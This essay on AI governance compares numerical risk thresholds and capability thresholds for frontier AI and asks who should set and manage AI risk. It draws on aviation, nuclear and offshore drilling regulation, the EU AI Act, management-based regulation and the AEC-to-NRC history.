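The best-known risk threshold comes from American aviation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites Federal Aviation Administration guidance that failures which would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. The threshold applies to failures of the aircraft, not to crashes from every cause.

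| Who sets the limit | What it limits | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian operators (example) | Deaths of workers, on average | 10 per 100 million hours of exposure |
| Norwegian operators (example) | Death of the most exposed member of the public | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 per person-year |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per person-year |
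| US Federal Aviation Administration | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

Knochenhauer and colleagues give the HSE's general limits as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per person-year, with risks below the lower figure "broadly acceptable". Koessler and colleagues give the same two numbers for Britain's nuclear limits, but per plant-year. Both describe the death of a member of the public, so the sensible reading of the nuclear limits is the yearly risk that a plant adds for one exposed person. Someone could easily misread "per plant-year" as the chance that the plant kills anybody at all. That would be a far stricter limit, because if 20,000 people each faced a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, two of them would die in an average year.

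Public limits are also often less binding than they sound. Behrens and Özcan describe the American core-damage figure as something operators have to demonstrate. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as quoted by Koessler and colleagues, describes its safety goals more loosely, as a guide to whether existing plants need new general requirements. Knochenhauer and colleagues found that most nuclear regulators treat numerical criteria as indicators. If a plant misses one, its operator has to find out why and fix the problem, and regulators are stricter with new plants. Regulators are cautious partly because a plant's calculated risk can change a lot when analysts improve their methods or data, even if the plant stays the same.

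Authorities have no scientific method for deciding how much risk is acceptable. A principle used mainly on German railways starts from the rate of death by natural causes among children aged 5 to 15, which is the lowest of any age group, at about 2 in 10,000 a year in well-developed countries. It assumes that a person is exposed to 20 technical systems at once and lets each one add at most 5% of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year. Across all 20 systems, the principle in effect allows technology to double a child's yearly risk of death. Engineers could not have derived that allowance from data, though it may be reasonable.

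Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Many limit the probability of an individual's death to 1 in a million a year. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for Swiss fixed installations and tunnels. Some avoid numbers. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reports that Germany used a purely qualitative method that did not estimate frequencies.

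When a public body decides how much risk is acceptable, people can find the limit and dispute it. But the 100,000-fold disagreement between governments shows that this does not guarantee a sensible limit.

### Objections to official limits

Officials can set a risk limit even if they know less about the technology than the companies do, because setting a limit takes different knowledge from meeting one. An official can decide that an oil platform must not expose its neighbours to more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death without knowing how to design a blowout preventer. Norway's system rests on a version of the idea that companies know more. Under its *internal control* principle, the operator has full responsibility for identifying and controlling hazards.

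An official who sets a risk limit needs to know roughly what is achievable, since an impossible limit amounts to a ban, and somebody has to check the company's figures. Aven and colleagues warn that risk criteria only seem to make supervision easier, because both the regulator and the industry still need a lot of expertise to judge whether a company meets them. In frontier AI, neither the company nor the government could estimate the risk of a terrorist attack well on its own. Koessler and colleagues note that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, whereas governments hold intelligence about malicious actors and weak points in society's defences.

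A second worry is that companies will do only enough to meet a fixed limit. The Norwegian experience supports this. Aven and colleagues think the present system tends to keep safety at its existing level, and Ersdal complains that analysts spend their effort on trivial checks instead of comparing alternatives and looking for improvements. But the companies wrote those limits themselves, so these complaints are hardly a reason to let companies set them. A tight public limit would at least force companies to make some improvements in order to meet it.

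The usual remedy is the British principle that risk must be *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. An authority sets two limits on risk. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit. If the risk is between the two limits, the company must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If the risk is below the lower limit, the company does not have to make strenuous efforts to reduce it. In the example, a measure that costs $50m and is worth $250m to society would plainly be compulsory.

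Critics call ALARP vague, and some say it discourages innovation. Ersdal says it has been hard to apply in Norway because it relies on somebody inside the company wanting to find good measures, and companies often fall back on calculations of expected present value. If they use their own losses in those calculations, the $50m measure is worth only $25m and ALARP becomes much weaker. The authority therefore has to specify what counts as a benefit as well as the two limits.

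The last objection is about legitimacy. Officials are not the people who will be hurt, and a number can make a political choice look like a technical one. Aven and colleagues expected numerical criteria to give experts more power and leave less room for the cooperation between unions, employers and the state on which Norwegian offshore safety depends. Even a limit set by a ministry can therefore exclude the public. This is a good reason to consult people before setting a limit, but a poor reason to let companies set it, since they have even less of a mandate.

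### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The commitment let them define these thresholds in several ways, including by model capabilities or estimated risk.

The companies that had published thresholds by then had based them on capabilities. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as being able to give useful help with a biological weapon, that triggers set safeguards. A *risk threshold*, the kind of limit found in aviation or nuclear power, states a likelihood and a severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must not increase, by more than a certain number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

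The same capability threshold can correspond to different levels of risk because harm also depends on things outside the model. Suppose a model raises a terrorist group's chance of carrying out a biological attack from 1% to 3%. If two groups try each year, the model adds 2 × 2% = 0.04 expected attacks a year. If 20 groups try, it adds 0.4. If 20 groups try but safeguards remove 90% of the extra help, it adds 0.04 again. The model's capability is the same in all three cases. A company that sets its threshold by capability has taken a view on how many groups will try, how well the safeguards work and how many attacks are too many, but it need not write any of this down.

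Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too loose. It can also make a threshold too strict, for instance if few attackers have access to the model or if society has strengthened its defences.

Supporters of risk thresholds give four reasons for them. A limit stated in deaths or dollars measures the harm itself, which is what the public cares about. The same units can cover different dangers, so a company would not accidentally tolerate ten times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. A limit fixed in advance, like a risk assessment policy, is also harder to change to accommodate an inconvenient result. Because the limit does not prescribe particular safeguards, developers can look for better or cheaper ones.

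The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why models fail. A strict limit would also reward a company for producing a low estimate, and the uncertainty would make a biased estimate hard to detect. People can use a general-purpose model in so many ways that a regulator would also have to say which harms count. It might, for example, include attacks that use an AI system but exclude job losses caused by one.

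For these reasons Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly in the background:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm.
3. Use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.
4. Make that level the capability threshold, and rely mainly on it for decisions about real models.

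For now, they want the limit to inform these decisions but not determine them, and to carry more weight as estimates improve. They encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds but think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define them.

In Norwegian work on a much older technology, Abrahamsen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think numerical criteria can work for familiar platforms, though by that stage specific technical requirements often work as well. For entirely new kinds of problem, they expect numerical criteria to be of little help, and they emphasise gathering knowledge and making systems robust to surprises. Frontier AI poses problems of this new kind, so an authority might do better to begin with a limit in words, such as a requirement to show that a release leaves the public no less safe from biological attack than before, and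 add numbers as the evidence improves. As with a numerical limit, somebody would have to set it, and they would also have to decide what evidence would show that a release meets it.

The scope of a limit also affects how strict it is. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 per million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later set a single limit of 100 per million for all three combined, which is about the same total. If a developer had a separate limit of 0.1% for each of ten kinds of catastrophe, it could meet every one and still run a total risk of about 1%. The period a limit covers matters too. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's business cycle, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

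Little of this is settled practice. In 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still listed both setting criteria and deciding whether to accept a risk as open problems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves each company to define its own acceptance criteria, which is close to the Norwegian arrangement that Abrahamsen and Aven criticised.

### Marginal risk

Cybercrime and terrorism existed before frontier AI, so it seems fair to hold a developer responsible only for the risk its model adds, called the *marginal risk*. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure for dangers that AI makes worse, as long as it is expressed as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. For a new danger, such as an AI system escaping human control, the whole risk counts.

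A limit on the risk that each new model may add does not limit total risk if the baseline includes the models already released. Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 1%, and a rule lets each new model raise it by up to 0.2 percentage points from its level on the day of release. If five developers in turn release models that each add 0.2 points, all five comply, but the yearly chance doubles to 2%.

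The rule can fail even more badly when models are close substitutes. If five equally dangerous models are on the market, an attacker who loses access to one can use another. Each developer can then truthfully claim that its own model adds almost no risk, although withdrawing all five would make the public much safer. Koessler and colleagues also warn against counting models that competitors are only expected to release, because each company might then act recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

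A new railway system in France must be, overall, at least as safe as any equivalent existing one. Each improvement becomes the standard for the next system, so risk can only stay level or fall. By contrast, a rule that lets each AI model be slightly worse than the status quo raises the accepted level of risk with every release.

There is a reasonable case for a moving baseline, because blocking a model that really adds no risk deprives the public of its benefits and protects nobody. Under a fixed baseline, however, if the total increase may not exceed 0.2 points, the first developer in the example uses up the whole allowance and the other four may release nothing. Somebody would have to divide the allowance among the five or make the first developer reduce its share, and no company can impose that on its competitors. This argument for a public limit holds even if all five developers have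 society's interests at heart, because they could not keep the total down if each looked only at its own model.

### "Acceptable" in Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes acceptable risk a legal requirement without specifying how much risk is acceptable. Article 9 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in education, employment and policing, but not frontier models as such. Article 9(5) requires risk management to leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", wording that does not specify who makes the judgement.

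The wording goes back to a dispute that *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* covered while the law was still in draft. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" as well as to an acceptable level. Read literally, this would require developers to keep adding precautions regardless of cost, and there is always another one to add. European rules on medical devices used the same phrase, and the Commission had insisted that economic considerations play no part in applying them. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document.

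The European Parliament wanted developers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", weigh precautions against a system's benefits, and consult experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. The remaining risk would have to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". In their article, Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred this version, arguing that a strict rule everyone quietly bends earns less trust than a reasonable one that makes companies explain their trade-offs. That seems right, but whoever weighs precautions against benefits still decides whose losses count. The final version of the sentence on acceptable risk also dropped the word "reasonably".

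Under the 2021 proposal, most developers would have certified their own systems against technical standards. They would have been the first to judge how much risk was acceptable, and standards bodies would have shaped those judgments day to day.

A standing panel is one way to give affected groups the say that Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted them to have. Partial precedents include the public consultation on America's nuclear safety goals and Norway's cooperation between unions, employers and the state. People who live near a reactor or work on an offshore platform are easy to identify, but a frontier model could harm people almost anywhere, including in countries with no say over the developer, so the panel would need members who could speak for more than one industry or electorate. It could take on questions that risk estimates cannot settle, such as how to count deaths abroad or how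 cautious to be when the evidence is thin. Developers could tell the panel what different limits would cost them, but they should not vote on the limit. Because the panel would be unelected, a government or legislature would still have to adopt the limit.

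## Why leave risk management with the developer?

To keep a model within a public limit on risk, somebody has to choose the training data, test the model, install filters, watch for misuse and withdraw a feature when it goes wrong. Laws and guidelines on AI generally leave this work to the companies that build and use the systems.

Many experts also see risk management as the developer's job. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which they saw each other's reasons and could change their answers. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose models had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. The public, who were among the most exposed to harm, mostly got 2 or 3.

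Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for most risks, so the survey doesn't settle who should do what. Its definition of responsibility combined the duty to act, the ability to act and the actor's part in causing the harm, so a developer and a regulator could both deserve a 5 for quite different work.

### Control and knowledge

The simplest argument for leaving risk management with the developer is that the developer controls the system. A regulator can order a company to make a model refuse requests for malware, but only someone with access to the model can retrain it. The company can also act sooner. Its engineers can block an account as soon as they notice misuse, whereas an official has to hear about the problem and then find a legal power to deal with it.

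Some of the most useful risk management also happens before an outsider would normally see the model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system could cause harm during training, whereas an aircraft becomes dangerous mainly when it starts flying. The paper recommends that developers do most of their risk management before the final training run. Strong protection against model theft takes a long time to build, and early work avoids the commercial pressure that comes with a release date.

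A developer's control over a model weakens after release, however. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), other people can alter their own copies and remove the safeguards. Business customers also connect models to data and tools that the developer never sees. The argument from control is therefore strongest before release, which gives the developer a reason to be careful about what it releases.

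The other main argument is that the developer knows the system best. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, say that rules have to generalise, so they only work when products are fairly similar and their problems are well understood. AI models differ in their design, training and data, they change quickly, and people use them for very different things. A fixed rule for all of them can easily miss the problem. For example, a regulator might ban developers from using race as a variable, but a model could still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race. The ban might even stop developers from checking for this.

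Suppose the public limit is 1% and two developers each have a model with a risk of 2%. Developer A's risk comes mainly from people asking a chatbot for dangerous instructions, while Developer B's comes mainly from an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that has access to computer networks.

| Safeguard | Cost | A's risk afterwards | B's risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on users' questions | $20m | 0.8% | 1.9% |
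| Restrictions on network access | $20m | 1.9% | 0.8% |

A rule that requires the filter makes B spend $20m and leaves it well over the limit. If each developer may choose its own safeguard, both can get to 0.8% for the same money.

But B may know which safeguard works and still not buy it, because much of the harm would fall on other people, as it would in an offshore accident. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to let it choose the safeguards, but not to let it decide how safe to be.

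### Who answers for a failed safeguard?

A developer that designed its own safeguards would also find it harder to blame anyone else if they failed. Suppose a regulator specifies a filter, the developer installs it exactly as told, and attackers find a way round it. The developer can say that it did what the law required. It also had little reason to look for the weakness beforehand, since it had to use that filter anyway.

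Coglianese and Crum make a related point by contrasting leashes with guardrails in their title. A leash works only while someone holds it, whereas a guardrail protects drivers without anybody watching it, so the word "guardrail" suggests that overseers can relax once the rule is in place.

The argument about blame is weaker than it looks, because a legislature can make a company liable for harm even if it followed every rule. A company can also deflect blame when the regulator has only approved the company's own plan, by pointing to the approval. A better reason for regulators to stay out of detailed design is that they would otherwise have to judge their own work later, as would assessors who recommend a safeguard.

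### Management-based regulation

A regulator can let a company design its own safeguards without simply trusting it to do so well. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) analysed laws that require companies to plan how they will achieve a public goal but leave them some freedom over the means. In a 2001 working paper, they described this as moving discretion from the regulator to the company, with general government guidelines for judging how well the company manages. Their cases came from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

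They contrasted it with two more traditional approaches:

| Approach | What the law fixes | Possible rule for frontier AI | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | The safeguard | Install a specified filter | To know which safeguard suits each system |
| Performance-based | The result | Keep successful misuse below a stated rate | To measure the result |
| Management-based | The planning and oversight | Identify risks, choose safeguards, check them and revise the plan | To tell a good plan from a bad one |

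Management-based regulation is most attractive when companies differ too much for one technical rule and the regulator can't measure the result well enough to set a target. A fixed technical rule works well when an industry's products are alike and its problems have known solutions. If a product has a narrow job, the regulator can set an outcome target. For example, Coglianese and Crum think it would be reasonable to make an AI-assisted car brake pass the same test as any other brake. The harmful outputs of a general-purpose model may be too numerous or too hard to define for such a test, and an outsider may have no practical way to monitor them.

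An AI company would document what its system is for and how it could fail, then adopt procedures to reduce those risks. It might have to use red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. It would check whether the procedures worked, revise them and repeat the process. Regulators could ask to see the documents and the data behind them, and outside auditors could review the company's plan.

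A regulator that can't specify a safe design or measure whether the result is safe will also often struggle to judge whether a plan is any good. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged part of this difficulty, writing that people disagree about what counts as "good management" and that regulators have to involve themselves at several stages of production. Under management-based regulation, the state therefore prescribes less technical detail, but it doesn't necessarily need fewer staff or less expertise.

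### Evidence from pollution and food

The best-known test of the approach, Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective?*, concerns toxic chemicals in the United States. Fourteen states had adopted laws requiring plants to review their production processes and develop goals and procedures for reducing risk, without setting a pollution limit or prescribing a technology. Because other states had no such laws, Bennear could compare plants that had to plan with plants that did not.

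The comparison matters because pollution may be falling everywhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that average releases fell from 100 tonnes to 60 at plants with a planning duty, and from 100 to 75 at similar plants elsewhere. The law's estimated effect would be a reduction of 15 tonnes, not 40. Even that estimate would be too high if the states that passed such laws were also putting more pressure on polluters in other ways.

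Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear's study as evidence that planning laws reduced toxic air pollution. They also point to food safety planning, which requires producers to find and control the points where contamination could enter, and which research has linked to fewer foodborne illnesses. A separate statistical study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in the timing and content of states' pollution-prevention programmes and reports strong evidence that the programmes can affect pollution. It also notes that closer monitoring may raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

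This evidence is encouraging but limited. Coglianese and Nash wrote in *Management-Based Strategies* (2006) that relatively few empirical studies had been done.

The results may also transfer poorly to frontier AI. Researchers can measure what chemical plants release each year and see whether a law reduced it. Nobody could compare yearly totals of AI catastrophes in the same way, though the method might work for common harms such as fraud. Factories may also have had a financial reason to follow the plans, since a plant that wastes fewer chemicals can buy fewer. AI developers are unlikely to save money by adding safeguards against bioweapons.

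The benefits could fade too. A company's first plan is likely to find the easy improvements, and later plans may just repeat the first. Coglianese and Crum want companies to keep updating their plans to prevent this. A government that tried the approach on AI should measure its effect over several years before deciding that it works.

### Principles first, rules later

A duty to manage risk still has to include some standard for good management. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities under a set protocol. A specific rule makes it clearer to companies what they must do, and regulators can enforce it more cheaply. But it can go out of date or encourage companies to meet its wording without managing the risk well.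 A principle adapts better to new risks but leaves more room for argument over whether a company has complied.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's capacity. They think the requirements should then probably become more specific over time, though they would make some of them rules from the start. They expect the right level of detail to differ between requirements.

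They base this on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with some legal uncertainty.

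Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules. The sixth assumption seems the most doubtful. Checking that a company ran a specified test takes much less skill than deciding whether its overall approach to biological risk is adequate, and the company will usually have more experts than the regulator. If the regulator is weak, a few crude rules might protect people better than a sound principle it can't enforce.

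The order in which a government acts also matters because of the mismatch in incentives. If it adopts principles now but puts off hiring inspectors, it has followed only the part of the advice that companies will like best.

Coglianese and Crum are more sceptical of fixed rules as the main approach, but they don't reject them. A law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves, while the developer's plan covers less predictable dangers. In their reading, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also mix fixed rules with risk management. Article 9 requires a continuing risk management process, and Article 10 sets a more prescriptive standard for the statistical properties of training data.

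They would also have the regulator oversee developers more strictly where the possible harm is greater or the record is worse. If a particular training method had produced models that leaked sensitive information, for example, the regulator might require more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or its own approval of the management plan. To decide whether to regulate a use of AI, they suggest first asking whether a human doing the same task would need regulation. That test works for driving a car but helps less with a frontier model, which can do many tasks at once and at a scale no individual could match.

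### Separation inside the company

Leaving risk management with the developer does not mean leaving all of it with the people who build the model. Campos and colleagues borrow a structure from other industries that separates several jobs inside one company:

- A *risk owner*, normally a senior manager, makes the decisions about a particular risk and is personally responsible for it.
- A *chief risk officer* runs the risk management process and challenges those decisions but does not own the risks.
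- The board, often through a risk or audit committee, oversees senior management.
- *Internal audit* can investigate any process in the company and reports to the board's audit committee.

This is functional separation within a private organisation. The chief risk officer doesn't make the launch decision because somebody who makes a decision is badly placed to challenge it. The auditors report to the board because they may have to criticise the executives. Internal auditors may not understand the technology well enough, so Campos and colleagues want outside specialists as well.

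They also describe how a company could turn a public limit into daily decisions by pairing each capability threshold with a minimum strength for its safeguards. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on a cybersecurity test must have a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of a given amount of economic damage below 1%. If the company can't reach that level, it has to halt development until it can.

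Pairs fixed in advance make the chief risk officer's job easier, because executives can't easily drop one as a launch approaches. But a company could comply with every pair and still exceed the public limit, as with any capability threshold.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) goes further and proposes separating the people who estimate risk from everyone who manages it. The proposal is for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. A risk-monitoring team would report the probability of each bad outcome at every major stage, such as before training and before the project's own staff start using the model, and would forecast the risk several stages ahead. The project's leaders, board and safety teams would decide how to respond. Internal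 auditors would separately check whether staff followed the safety procedures and whether the procedures worked.

Hastings-Woodhouse knows that the National Research Council committee stopped short of recommending separate staff in 1983, partly because separating them might hinder communication. She argues that the stakes of AGI and the pressure to beat a rival country justify a separate team. Weekly meetings would keep information moving between the teams. The board could then compare two estimates, as in the release example, instead of seeing only the builders'.

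Commercial rivalry can distort judgement, as geopolitical rivalry can, so a private company could copy much of what Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. It would have more trouble copying the proposed board of technical experts, which Congress would give the legal power to approve or stop major steps. A company's directors usually answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a launch is late.

### Paper plans and internal pressure

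The most common objection to management-based regulation is that companies will write plans and ignore them. Coglianese and Crum accept that companies may comply only superficially, so they think some form of auditing is necessary. Campos and colleagues similarly warn that risk management can quickly become "purely performative" if nobody independent checks it.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how much can depend on the quality of a company's plan. A self-driving test car detected a woman crossing the road at night 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but it failed to identify her as a pedestrian or predict whether their paths would cross. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. That is possible, but the plan already relied on a human overseer in the car, who was allegedly watching television on her phone. An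 auditor would need to check what people did on the road as well as what the documents said they would do.

Pressure inside the company is harder to audit. Internal assessors depend on the company for their pay and promotion, and the executives above them may be eager to launch. Campos and colleagues note that managers at each level have incentives to report good news, which can filter out bad news. If each of four levels passed on 70% of the warnings it received, only 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) would reach the top, even if nobody lied. Letting internal audit report directly to the board bypasses some of those levels, and anonymous reporting channels bypass more.

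Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any worried member of the technical staff trigger a short halt, while longer halts would need increasingly senior approval. She compares this with the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line. Her proposal would move some power away from executives, though an employee who stops a training run that costs millions would need good protection from retaliation.

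None of these measures changes the company's interests. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer slowing down for safety takes on the competitive disadvantage itself, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. The board faces the same pressure. Good internal separation can give the directors an unbiased estimate of the risk, but it can't make them care about losses to people outside the company. That justifies an outside check and a public limit, but not having officials run the safeguards.

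### Who else should take part?

Who takes part in managing a model's risks should not depend on who owns it. The developer may know how the model works but little about how it hurts people, because many harms depend on conditions where it is used, such as a hospital's staffing or a school's rules. A company that manages risk alone will also tend to favour fixes its engineers can make, which are usually changes to the model.

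To limit sexual images made or shared without consent, a developer can filter its training data and block some outputs. But non-profit groups that work with victims know more about which images are abusive, and they keep databases that help companies recognise them. Whoever assembles a training dataset may be better placed to remove the images than each developer that later uses it. Websites have to take down copies already in circulation, and payment companies can refuse to serve sites that sell them.

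Sharing risk management makes it easier for everyone to avoid blame. If a developer, a charity and a dataset supplier all had a say in a filter that failed, each could blame the others. Outside experts may also disagree, or need access to information that would help an attacker. But the developer can consult people and remain responsible for managing the risk. The law could require it to seek advice from people who understand a particular harm, and to give written reasons when it rejects that advice. It would still choose the filter and be accountable if it failed, and an auditor could see which warnings it had received.

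## How have nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling divided the roles?

Companies manage the daily risks of nuclear plants, aircraft and oil platforms, much as AI developers do with their models. Governments have mostly left companies in that role, even after disasters. They have more often changed which body judges whether a company has done enough, and which ministry that body reports to.

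| Industry | Sets the risk policy | Assesses the risk | Manages the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Government and the national regulator | The operator first, then the regulator | The operator |
| Aviation | The state | The aviation authority, partly through the manufacturer's own staff | Manufacturers, airlines and airports |
| Offshore oil, UK since the early 1990s | Parliament and the safety regulator | The operator first, then the safety regulator | The operator |
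| Offshore oil, US before 2010 | The agency that also collected the revenue | The same agency | The operator |

### The international model for nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in the UN system, publishes safety standards for nuclear power. Many are not legally binding, as Behrens and Özcan note, and national authorities work out the details. Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the licensee (the organisation with permission to run a plant) has the prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. Designers and contractors also have duties, but these do not reduce the licensee's responsibility.

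The government has to set up a regulator with enough legal power, money and technical skill. The regulator must be independent of the licensee and of anyone else who might put pressure on it. If the state runs the plant, the branch that operates it must be separate from the one that regulates it.

The licensee makes the first safety assessment. The IAEA's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities* requires the licensee to document the assessment, have it independently verified and submit the result to the regulator. Nobody may build or start up a plant until the regulator is satisfied that the safety measures are adequate. The licensee repeats the assessment as equipment ages or knowledge improves, and has to satisfy the regulator each time.

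Governments and regulators share risk policy. The highest levels of government often decide whether a country should have nuclear power, while a regulator may decide whether the benefits of a particular plant outweigh its risks. The IAEA treats medical radiation as a special case, in which doctors mostly judge the benefits and risks patient by patient, because the patient who bears the risk also gets most of the benefit. A reactor's neighbours, by contrast, bear the risk of a plant that mainly benefits other people.

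### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not fit this model, because from 1954 it had to both develop civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the safety work. According to the NRC's own history, people raised the idea of separate agencies soon after 1954, but it seemed premature while there was hardly an industry to regulate.

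The AEC's two jobs soon gave it a stake in the size of its own risk estimates. In 1957, a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory found that a reactor accident in which the emergency cooling and the containment both failed could kill 3,400 people and cause $7bn of damage. After polling experts, the AEC put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure. With 100 reactors, that probability implies an average of 0.34 deaths a year, while a probability of one in 10,000 would imply 34. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a later AEC chair called the study an "albatross around our necks", and refuting it became a priority. An independent assessor might also have wanted to redo a study of such an extreme accident, but would have had no stake in producing a lower estimate.

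A dispute about warm water gives better evidence that the AEC's promotion of nuclear power affected how it regulated the industry. Power plants returned their cooling water to rivers and lakes 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which could harm fish, and the problem was worse at nuclear plants because they used heat less efficiently. In the late 1960s the AEC refused to regulate this, saying the law gave it authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress introduced bills to give it that authority, the AEC opposed them unless plants burning fossil fuels had to meet the same conditions. It feared that nuclear power would otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage, which is a reasonable concern for an energy ministry but not for a safety regulator.

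In 1971, failed experiments raised doubts about the systems meant to keep a reactor core from melting if it lost its coolant. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published interim safety criteria before its own task force on the question had finished. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC acted hastily to avoid licensing delays and a loss of public confidence. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had doubts about the criteria. The AEC then held hearings that lasted 135 days, produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts and showed the public that its experts disagreed. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim criteria.

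The AEC's double role hurt it even when most experts were on its side. In 1969 two scientists at a laboratory it funded argued that there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the permitted dose of radiation. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most radiation specialists thought the real risk was far smaller, since the limit applied to somebody standing at a plant's boundary all year. In 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100 anyway, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new levels.

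According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it, though not all for the same reason. Critics compared the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to a fox guarding a henhouse, whereas President Nixon, facing an energy crisis, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. The law President Ford signed that October divided the AEC into the NRC and a research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The split was not purely a safety reform, since some of its supporters hoped it would lead to more reactors.

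The NRC did much the same work as the AEC's regulatory staff, but its decisions were now final, and officials responsible for developing nuclear power could not easily overrule them. Two months after the NRC opened, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a lit candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

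A worse accident followed in March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a stuck valve and operators' mistakes melted about half of a reactor's core. Very little radiation escaped. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed on the lesson. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to review operating data, tightened operator training and paid more attention to small failures. Its independence had given it the final say on safety, but it also needed information about what was going wrong in the plants.

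### Fukushima

Until 2012, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry, was responsible for checking the agency's work.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup power equipment. Three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, more than twice the height it had planned for. It ordered further study instead of building defences, and it gave the regulator the figure only four days before the disaster.

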